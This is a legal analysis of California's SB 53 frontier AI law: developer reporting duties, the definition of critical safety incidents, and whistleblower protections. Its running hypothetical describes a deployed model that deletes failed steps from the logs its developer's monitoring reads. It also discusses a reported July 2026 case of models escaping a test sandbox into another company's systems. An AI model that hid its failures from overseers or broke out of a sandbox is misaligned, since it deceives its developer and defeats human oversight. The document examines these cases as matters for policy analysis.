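# Whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 and what insiders can reveal about deployed AI models

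## What SB 53 makes AI developers report after a model is released

SB 53 is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, the first of its kind in any US state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. One part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Transparency Act), requires the companies that build these models to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report certain incidents to the state. Another part, a new chapter of the Labor Code, protects some of their employees when they report dangers or violations of the law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed the senator's stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047.

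The value of an employee's report depends on what the employer already has to disclose, which is fairly little for a model in public use.

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer reviews the work of a model that customers have used for four months. The model carries out long programming jobs on its own. The researcher notices that when a step fails, the model sometimes deletes the failure from the record that the company's monitoring software reads. Nobody has been harmed, and the safety report the company published at release doesn't mention the behavior. Whether the company must tell anyone outside it depends on a few of SB 53's definitions, and quite possibly it doesn't have to.

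The researcher has a misalignment finding, which is evidence that a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend, such as deceiving its overseers or exceeding its authority. The finding is also post-deployment evidence, because it concerns a model's risks and appeared after the developer had made the model available to others. The statute uses neither term, and its reporting duties are triggered by releases, calendar dates and incidents.

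### Which companies and which risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model built from broad data) with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to the researcher's finding apply only to large frontier developers.

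SB 53 does not require any agency to publish a list of the companies that qualify, so outsiders have to work it out. The San Francisco Public Press's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) named five when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. As of January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

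That count is out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model above the computing threshold, and it projects rapid growth in the number of such models. Anthropic, which the Institute's count leaves out, has published a framework written for SB 53 and describes itself as a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the same five companies as the Public Press among those that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. Those five are probably the best working list for late 2026, but the list doesn't establish which companies the law covers. A company can publish a framework for other reasons, and whether it crosses the computing threshold may depend on training runs that outsiders cannot see. In November 2026, *Trust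 but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treated which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes use inside the company and access given to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model.

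The definition that does most of the work is that of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of these kinds:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
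- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a human, however large, and might also exclude hundreds of deaths spread over separate events.

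Deleting failures from a log is far less serious than causing fifty deaths. The researcher's finding meets the definition only if someone can argue that a model that hides its failures from its monitors is on the way to evading its developer's control, and that this could foreseeably lead to a disaster of the required size. That argument is reasonable, but a company could dispute it in good faith.

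### The five duties

The Transparency Act contains four duties to publish or report and one prohibition.

| Duty, and who has it | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework (large frontier developers) | Standing duty; review at least yearly; revised text within 30 days of a material change | How the company sets danger thresholds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, secures its models, handles incidents and manages internal use | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
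| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions and a contact route. Large developers add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use (large frontier developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | No |
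| Critical safety incident report (all frontier developers) | Discovery of an incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | No, apart from anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
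| Ban on materially false or misleading statements (all frontier developers) | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about compliance with their framework | None: the ban limits statements and creates no report | None | Not applicable |

The state prescribes very little of what goes into a framework. The company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the law binds it to them, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A vague framework therefore requires less of a company than a specific one.

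Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 gives the government no authority to review the redactions, whereas the vetoed bill would have given the attorney general access to unredacted plans.

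Documents sent to the Office of Emergency Services, the California agency that runs the reporting portal, are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies' assessments of internal-use risk public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a September 11 hearing, lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes lawmakers made in response to opposition. From 2027 the agency will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will not identify the models involved, as Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters.

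Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that takes confidential reports from both developers and the public. The agency must review the developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Of the five duties, only the incident report is tied to events that can happen at any time in a model's life, so the definition of an incident largely decides what the state hears about a released model. The statute lists four kinds:

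- **Stolen or altered weights.** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights," if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.
- **Catastrophe.** "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury."
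- **Deception.** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place.

Only the deception category applies before anyone is hurt, and it has two further conditions. The behavior must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

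The exclusion for evaluations presumably has a sensible purpose. Developers build tests that give a model the motive and the chance to deceive, and they would have a reason to test less if every deception in those tests were an incident. But the exclusion also means that whether a behavior is reportable can depend on how someone found it. In the example, the researcher saw the deletions in customers' work, outside any evaluation. If a colleague had first found the same behavior in a test built to provoke concealment, that result would not have been an incident. A developer that looks for deception only with such tests will therefore never find a case it has to report as an incident.

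Press accounts sometimes describe the exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI said this one was designed to measure hacking. Even so, an official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

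The emphasis on harm came late in the drafting. The July 2025 draft would have required companies to report the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, the San Francisco Public Press found. An amendment of September 5 limited the duty to thefts that lead to injury or death. New York's bill, then awaiting its governor's decision, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." California kept a version of that idea only for deception. The Labor Code chapter of SB 53 has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It also includes thefts of weights that cause loss of property, and it applies to foundation models generally, not just those above the computing threshold. So an event can be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules without being one that the developer has to report.

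There is a case for the high bar for reporting. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms, which gives companies room to experiment. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, grant that a high bar lowers the burden on companies, but add that governments that receive less information may be less able to deal with later harms. For misalignment findings, that concern seems to outweigh the lighter burden, since such findings are usually valuable because they come before the harm.

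### How a finding made after release can fall between the duties

Each duty can now be applied to the model that deletes its failures.

The finding would most naturally go in the transparency report, which the company published four months ago. The company must publish a new one only when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define substantial modification, but it requires the company's own framework to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. If the company retrains the model to stop the deletions, it may conclude that the change is minor and publish nothing. If it concludes that the change is substantial, the new report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments of the modified version but need not describe what the old version did.

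The summary of risk from internal use comes closer to covering the researcher's discovery. Companies that sell a model to programmers may well use it themselves, and the statute requires the framework to cover a very similar risk, that of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The statute has no matching requirement for use by customers. But the company sends the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so if it has not assessed the deletions as a catastrophic risk, it has nothing to summarize. Any summary it sends stays confidential.

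That leaves the incident report. The deletions deceived the developer, interfered with monitoring, and happened outside an evaluation. It is an open question whether they also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to decide. A company has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident after discovering it. That deadline applies if the company concludes from its logs that the model is learning to evade oversight, but it never starts if the company sincerely judges the behavior to be a nuisance. The statute offers no test for choosing between these readings. In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information as another choice California has yet to settle.

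Many other misalignment findings leave less room for argument. The deception category does not cover a model that misleads its users but not its developer, or one that openly oversteps its authority. The developer does not have to file an incident report in these cases unless someone has died or suffered bodily injury, or a catastrophe has happened.

This fits poorly with the Legislature's stated aims. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature says that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence." Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on safety, partly because the law lacks real-time monitoring.

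### Whether concrete risks are left to employees

Ganz and Koch, who both work on whistleblowing in AI, argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law puts the burden of reporting concrete catastrophic risks from released models "solely on whistleblowers." Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. They say a company must publish an assessment for each model but need not give the specifics of any risk, update the assessment when a new risk appears, or act on a risk before harm has occurred. In their view, this leaves the moral duty to warn with a loosely defined group of safety employees, who risk their livelihoods by speaking up. The Institute for Law & AI agrees with their central legal point, that no provision requires a company to report a danger to the Office of Emergency Services simply because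 it is specific and substantial.

The word "solely" overstates the law. The deception category requires a report even before any harm occurs, and large developers must summarize the results of their risk assessments at release, which discloses at least some of the specifics. The more interesting question is whether the two remaining duties, to follow the framework and to make no false statements, cover findings made after release.

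If a company's framework says it will reassess a released model whenever it finds new signs of deception, and add safeguards if the risk has grown, failing to do either violates SB 53. But the statute does not require companies to make that commitment. The review of assessments that every framework must describe takes place when the company decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A company that commits to nothing about the months afterwards does not break its framework by failing to reassess the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the general point to Fortune, saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

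The best public example of this duty in practice also comes from Johnston's group, the Midas Project. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The safety documents for its next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, did not include these tiers. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance and that its approach is still based on an older internal policy, under which it did publish evaluations. According to the Midas Project, that older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

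Whoever is right, the dispute counts against Ganz and Koch in one respect, because outsiders spotted the apparent gap by comparing two published documents, without a whistleblower. They could do so because the gap was in paperwork due at release. Outsiders cannot learn from a website whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally without publishing them, or what it has learned about those models since.

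The ban on false statements works differently. Suppose the company truthfully wrote at release that it had seen no sign of the model evading its monitoring. The researcher's finding does not make that statement a violation, because the ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. But the finding changes the circumstances for later statements. If an executive who knows about the deletions repeats the assurance a month later, it is hard to see how the exemption could apply, provided the assurance is material and concerns catastrophic risk. Saying nothing is safer for the company, because the ban creates no duty to correct an earlier statement. It is unclear from the text whether a company "makes" a statement by leaving an outdated report on its website.

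Both duties therefore cover post-deployment evidence, but only if the company has made a promise or keeps making statements. Proving a violation of either duty requires knowing about the finding, and at that point only people inside the company know. Ganz and Koch overstate the law, but they are nearly right about what happens in practice to a finding like the researcher's.

They think the Office of Emergency Services could provide a remedy, because they read the law as letting it specify in detail what companies must assess. The enacted text does not clearly give the agency that power. It requires the agency to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it leaves even the timing of the summaries largely to the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a different change, asking the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to have developers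 monitor them for conduct that could defeat another company's security controls and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That amendment would address break-ins by unreleased models. A model already on sale that hides its failures from its own developer, but does not break into anything, would still be unreportable.

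## Who may report what, and to whom, without being punished

When a developer has no duty to report a finding, the state will hear about it only if someone inside the company reports it. SB 53 protects some potential reporters much better than others. In the case of the model that deletes its own failures, for example, suppose two people discover the deletions. One is a researcher on the company's safety team, and the other is an engineer on the product team who found them while fixing a bug for a customer.

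The researcher can probably take the finding to California's attorney general even if the company has broken no law, as long as the researcher has good reason to think it points to a catastrophe. The engineer probably needs good reason to think the company broke the law. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law protects either of them if they go to a newspaper instead.

Two sections of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects a limited group of employees when they report violations or dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, protects employees in every industry, but only when they report violations.

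### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee," defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk ..." The definition mentions no job titles. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it could be read to cover only the safety team, only the part of that team that handles catastrophic risks, or a large share of the workforce. For example, anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, because the Labor Code counts a theft of model weights that causes loss of property as one. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but expects that courts may have to settle the question.

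SB 53's text favors the broad reading, because it directs courts to construe the law liberally and makes responsibility for any one of the three activities enough. An earlier draft, which protected contractors and advisers "involved with" assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk, gives the narrow reading some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, reprints a complaint from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce that this phrase could include anyone who works on trust and safety or on testing a model. The enacted law uses "responsible for" instead, and a company's lawyers could argue that lawmakers made the change to meet the complaint.

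The broad reading seems better for people whose assigned work includes some part of the risk. But "responsible" has to exclude some people, most likely those who discover a danger by accident. The safety researcher qualifies on either reading. The engineer probably doesn't, unless the job includes maintaining the monitoring software that the model tampers with. In that case the engineer has a decent argument, but relying on it without a lawyer's advice could put the engineer's career at risk.

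The definition excludes several groups. Contractors are the most important, because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) and to run safety evaluations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its September analysis that the final amendments left red-teamers and auditors without protection. The Institute adds that firms that evaluate models have no protection for helping a government investigation either. It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could claim in court to be an employee. The Labor Code governs only employment under California law, so it would presumably not cover a researcher whom a Californian developer employs in London under an English contract.

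### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety (the danger ground), or that the developer has violated the Transparency Act (the violation ground).

For both, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses the danger or the violation. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable grounds at the time. The Institute calls this standard friendly to whistleblowers and notes that it matches existing California law. The company's internal process accepts any report made in good faith, so an employee who lacked reasonable cause could use that process properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company identified and punished them.

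Under Section 1107.1, an employee must reasonably believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and that the risk behind it meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic, but doesn't have to prove how much damage the risk would cause. Some critics make the standard sound harder than this. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably prove" the extent of the damage. Rosenberg is right, though, that the employee's belief has to cover a great deal. The Institute worries that this will deter people from reporting, because the risks are new and nobody can calculate them well. It points out that on a literal reading a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report.

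In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who saw the breakout coming and warned a government body, and concludes that it is unclear whether current law would protect them. Under section 1107.1, that person would need to be a covered employee and to have reasonable cause to expect over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, so accurately predicting the breakout would probably not have been enough.

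The danger ground also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, compares such risks to those of the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. The exclusion matters more than it might have a few years ago because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It limits only the danger ground, so an employee can still report that a developer broke the Transparency Act in connection with federal work.

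Section 1107.1 is more useful than the developer's own duties for evidence that appears after a release, because the employee's right to report doesn't depend on a release date, a reporting schedule or a "substantially modified" version. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's deployment as well as its development, so it includes the risk from continuing to sell a dangerous model. The section applies to a frontier developer's foundation models generally, including older and smaller ones.

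### Whether harm must already have happened

According to several accounts of SB 53, employees get protection only after someone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the law protects whistleblowers for only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require an injury or death to have occurred. Luskin lists only those three, omitting the fourth, deception, and objects that concerns shouldn't have to result in such events to be worth reporting.

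Both accounts confuse who may report with what they may report. In section 1107, the term "critical safety incident" appears in the definition of a covered employee. That definition refers to the "risk of" such incidents, so a person whose job is to prevent deaths qualifies before anyone has died. Section 1107.1(a) describes what that person may report. It refers to a danger that results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk," and doesn't mention critical safety incidents. When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected employees who report before harm occurs, he answered, hesitantly but correctly, "I think it would be before or after."

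The definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but the definition of catastrophic risk has no such exclusion. So a colleague who found the deletions in such a test could still make a protected disclosure about the danger, even though the company would have no incident to report.

The misreading has some basis. An employee who foresees a smaller accident, such as a loss of control that might injure one person, isn't protected for reporting it as a danger, because the risk isn't catastrophic. The warning doesn't yet qualify as a report of a violation either, because the company has to report that kind of incident only after an injury. The Institute criticizes SB 53 for this, saying that protecting warnings about possible incidents would have helped prevent them.

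### How courts might read "specific and substantial danger"

SB 53 doesn't define this phrase, but Congress has used nearly the same words for decades in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." The leading case on its meaning is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The department fired Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, after she told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and parkways less safe.

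In 2008 the court set out what a judge should weigh in such a case:

- how likely the harm is, since a harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't count;
- how soon it may occur, since a harm in the near future makes a danger more specific than one in the distant future;
- what the harm would be, which determines whether the danger is substantial.

In 2010 the court ruled that the law protected what Chambers had said about the dangers to public safety of having too few officers on patrol. Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts have not read the federal phrase to require a catastrophe. California added that requirement by specifying that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

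California courts don't have to follow *Chambers*, but the wording is close enough that lawyers for both sides will presumably cite it. Severity would be easy to show in a report about a misaligned model, because any catastrophic risk is severe by definition, but likelihood and timing would be harder. "The model hides its failures from its monitors, and models that do this may one day escape control" sounds a lot like a harm that occurs only under speculative conditions.

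The researcher could strengthen the case with evidence that ties the deletions to a particular way of causing harm. For example, if an electric utility uses the model to maintain its control software, and the logs show that the model concealed failed safety checks there, the harm is more likely, nearer and easier to describe. It would also help if the company's own framework treats evading monitors as a warning sign. Researchers usually get such evidence by investigating further, which takes time and the employer's cooperation. Many findings of misalignment would probably fail the test when first made, even if they later prove serious.

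### The four permitted recipients

Section 1107.1 protects a report to any of these recipients:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee can choose among the permitted recipients and doesn't have to report to the company first. The developer may not adopt a policy or make a contract that prevents such a report, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully block it.

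Luskin finds it unclear whether the list means California's attorney general or the federal one. The state's seems clearly intended, because the section lets employees use the whistleblower hotline that California's attorney general runs. The distinction makes little difference, since the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway. Luskin also questions whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which is harder to resolve. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, expressly names members of Congress, but SB 53 does not.

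The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though that agency receives developers' incident reports and runs a portal for the public. Under the literal text of section 1107.1, a researcher who reports a danger there that breaks no law has no protection. Inside the company, a recipient who isn't the employee's superior must also be a covered employee, which a company lawyer or human resources manager might not be. The section doesn't protect a report to a colleague without authority over the problem, an outside expert, a state legislator, a journalist or the public.

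According to the Assembly committee's summary of the law governing the hotline, the attorney general's office or the agency that takes over a call must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review.

### The route open to every employee

The engineer has to rely on section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The employee can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. They can also give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. The engineer is therefore protected when reporting a violation to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of the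 Transparency Act this way.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect warnings about dangers that involve no violation of law. An engineer who tells a manager that a model could help cause a disaster, but that the company is breaking no law by selling it, would not be protected, however well founded the warning.

This is less of a limitation than it was before 2026, because the Transparency Act created new violations to report. The Institute lists several, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to follow the published framework, and a failure to report a critical safety incident on time. The last is the most useful to the engineer, because a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident and the deletions may qualify as one. If the company learned of the deletions a month ago and filed nothing, the engineer can report a suspected violation. The engineer would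 need reasonable cause to believe that the risk has materially increased, which may be easier to show than a specific and substantial danger. So the violation route could sometimes protect a report about a misaligned model even if the report would fail the danger test, and both of them can use it.

The engineer has to know, or have good reason to suspect, that the company didn't file. That is difficult because incident reports are confidential, and someone on a product team may never learn whether one exists. The Institute thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed, to avoid mistaken reports to the attorney general. A false statement is similarly hard to spot from a product team. If an executive assures customers that the model has never evaded its monitoring, the engineer knows this is untrue but may not know whether the executive had heard about the deletions,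 and the exemption for good-faith, reasonable statements depends on that.

If the researcher is a covered employee, the engineer isn't, and both have reasonable cause for their beliefs, the two sections apply as follows.

| What they report, and to whom | Protection for the safety researcher | Protection for the product engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic danger, no violation, to the attorney general or their own manager | Section 1107.1 | None |
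| The same danger, to the Office of Emergency Services | None, on a literal reading | None |
| Violation of the Transparency Act, to the attorney general or their own manager | Both sections | Section 1102.5 |
| Violation of the Transparency Act, to the Office of Emergency Services | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Danger below the catastrophic threshold, no violation, to anyone | None | None |
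| Anything, to the press or the public | None | None |

### Trade secrets

A useful report about a model's behavior often contains technical details that the company regards as trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes an immunity for such disclosures, but Congress wrote it for a different situation. Under the act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law."

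That covers an engineer who discloses a missed incident report. It would also cover an outside evaluator who did the same, though the evaluator could still lose the contract. On its face, it doesn't cover a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law. Adding a suspected violation to the report may not fully protect the researcher, because of the word "solely."

The researcher could also point out that Section 1107.1 stops the developer from using a contract to prevent a protected disclosure, and that suing an employee for making one looks like retaliation. A court might reason that if the company can't require employees to keep a secret from the attorney general, disclosing it to that office isn't misuse. But SB 53 contains no express immunity from trade-secret claims, and a California statute can't cancel a federal claim. The researcher's safest course is probably to describe the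 danger in general terms and let investigators ask for the details.

The engineer faces a different problem in state law. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so California's own rules give covered employees more protection, whereas the federal immunity favors reports about violations.

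### What an employee can do after retaliation

If the company dismisses the researcher three weeks after the report and blames a reorganization, the researcher can sue. The researcher has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees a great deal, because employers hold most of the evidence about their own motives. According to the Institute, the same burdens apply when any employee sues over a report of an SB 53 violation.

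The researcher can get relief before trial. A superior court must issue an appropriate injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether temporary relief is just. The injunction stays in force while the company appeals, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining the researcher for unrelated conduct. If the researcher wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees.

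The damages the researcher could win are less certain. Luskin points out that SB 53, unlike most whistleblower laws, doesn't specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. The Institute assumes a successful employee would be entitled to damages. SB 53 adds its remedies to those under "all other laws of this state," and Luskin asks whether that includes the common law, under which California employees can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. If so, both the researcher and the engineer might have a claim that doesn't depend on SB 53's strict definitions. Luskin also says SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to move a dispute out of open court.

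Equity is often a large part of AI employees' pay, and the Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention a company's power to take it back. Cancelling shares because of a protected report would be retaliation in the ordinary sense, but the employee might have to go to court to establish that.

The Institute puts the government penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's minimum revenue. The $1 million maximum applies only to violations of the Transparency Act, so a company could face a penalty a hundred times larger for failing to file an incident report than for firing the employee who pointed out the failure. Any real deterrent would come from the employee's lawsuit and the attention it attracts.

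### How the protections became narrower

Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, was broader than SB 53. It would have let employees report noncompliance to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. According to the Public Press's comparison, it would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they wrote that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might be clearly risky and yet break no law. They suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting whistleblowers who report a broader range of activities, perhaps with a good-faith standard like those in cybersecurity. The passage that the Assembly committee quotes from the report is more tentative than the Public Press's account, which describes a recommendation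 to protect any safety report from any employee or contractor.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 followed that advice fairly closely. It protected all employees and corporate officers, along with contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that helped them assess that risk. Whistleblowers needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk," but they did not also have to show that the danger was specific and substantial. The risk could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

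The Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for protection against abuse, which it said could affect a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. It also opposed calling contractors "employees," because this might cause legal trouble over their status later. It proposed defining a "covered person" to include both employees and contractors. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators."

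The decisive changes came between September 2 and 5, 2025, days before the final votes. Contractors, advisers and board members lost their protection, and only covered employees were still protected for reporting dangers. By then, the danger also had to be specific and substantial. Lawmakers had in effect adopted the coalition's suggestion of a "covered" category but dropped the part that kept contractors protected.

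The coalition still objected in a letter that the committee reprinted for the September 11 hearing. It argued that existing law already protected AI employees who reported illegal conduct, and that one industry shouldn't have its own rule. It called the new danger test inherently subjective, noting that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. It also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a law that protects reports of dangers to the public, but that example is weak because the act concerns fraud against shareholders. Sayidali and colleagues find that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and leave out most AI safety warnings.

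It isn't clear who asked for the September amendments. Wiener told the Public Press he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with the senator's office. Wiener's staff confirmed discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance." Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, gave the fullest public defense of the narrowing. Gandhi said that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly. Companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets and didn't want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private." Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, replied that the narrower scope threatens transparency in an industry with little regulation,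 and that the broadest definition protects the public as well as the whistleblower.

Gandhi's point about publicity only weakly justifies the changes. The July draft protected reports to the same kinds of recipients as the final law, and it didn't protect disclosures to the press either. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing them on. Excluding contractors does little to protect secrets, because contractors already know them and would be telling only the authorities or the developer.

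The concern about misuse is more serious. An employer facing a contributing-factor test may hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has just filed a weak complaint, and this will happen more often if the law covers more people. But the requirement of reasonable cause already filters out weak complaints, and lawmakers could have tightened it. Instead, they limited who can report a danger that breaks no law, excluding some of the people best placed to see how a released model behaves.

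Wiener has called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports about safety practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads have long protected such reports and also cover contractors. SB 53 did extend California's protections, which for most private employees had covered only reports of legal violations, but other laws had already gone further.

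### New York and Congress

The closest comparison is New York, whose AI safety law, the RAISE Act, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress.

| | Who has protection | Lawful dangers | Main remedies |
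| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Yes, if specific, substantial and catastrophic | Injunction, attorney's fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
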